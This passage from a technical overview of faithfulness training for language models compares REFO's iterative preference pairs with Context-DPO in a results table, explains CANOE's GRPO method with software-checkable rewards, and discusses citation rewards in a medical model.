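1. The model answers each question with and without the passage. The answer with the passage is chosen, and the one without it is rejected.
2. The newly trained model and its predecessor both answer with the passage. The new model's answer is chosen and the old one's is rejected. This stage can run twice, but stops if the model's test score no longer improves.

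In both stages, a separate model scores how well the passage supports each answer, and pairs whose scores are too close are dropped. The required gap grows over the rounds, from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first stage and from 0.1 to 0.3 in the second. The first stage constructs its rejected answers by withholding the passage, much as LongFaith does. The second relies on a difference in quality between two models, as delta learning does, but its weaker model is an earlier version of the one in training.

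Wang and colleagues compared REFO with the fixed, edited pairs of Context-DPO. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the passage. NQ-Swap has real search questions with altered passages, and the last column has ConFiQA's multi-step questions in which every fact is false:

| Model | Training | NQ-Swap | ConFiQA, all facts false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 73.5 | 33.7 |
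| | Context-DPO | 82.8 | 71.7 |
| | REFO | 90.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.4 | 40.2 |
| | Context-DPO | 82.1 | 47.0 |
| | REFO | 84.8 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.8 | 27.8 |
| | Context-DPO | 79.6 | 51.5 |
| | REFO | 87.8 | 69.8 |

REFO did better than Context-DPO in five of the six comparisons, even though only Context-DPO's training passages contain deliberately altered facts. On Qwen2.5-7B, REFO did worse on both kinds of multi-step question in ConFiQA. A variant that also accounts for the model's attention to the passage beat Context-DPO on those questions too.

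The comparison isn't quite even, because REFO's starting model had already received some fine-tuning for faithfulness. But a second experiment within REFO supports the same conclusion. Without the second stage, the Llama and Mistral models improved more slowly and levelled off at lower scores. Pairs made by withholding the passage were a good start, but adding pairs from successive versions of the model improved the results further.

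### Checkable answers instead of rejected ones

Reinforcement learning can work without prepared rejected answers. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce CANOE, a reinforcement learning method that generates four kinds of short questions whose answers software can check.

Training uses a form of group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. In standard GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. The method then compares each reward with the group:

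$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, $A_i$ is about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The wrong answers are always up-to-date sampled negatives, and their labels are as reliable as the check. But if all four are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. It could still learn from a preference pair with a correct answer written by someone else.

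Rewarding only short answers could harm longer ones, so CANOE trains on both at once with three rule-based rewards. Si and colleagues report large gains in faithfulness on 11 tasks, with higher scores than OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and o1. CANOE doesn't require people to label preferences, but it does need questions with short, definite answers, which many requests for a summary or an explanation don't have.

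Rules can also reward citations. In Alibaba's medical model, a citation earns points if it correctly names one of the expected documents, and loses points if it is wrong, repeated or invented. In one run, the share of answers with citations rose from 31% at step 100 to 60% at step 700, and citation accuracy rose from 82% to 96%. By step 750 the share had fallen back to 32%, though Xu and colleagues present the earlier gains as evidence that the method is efficient. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 93 answers, but a swing that large is unlikely to be chance alone.
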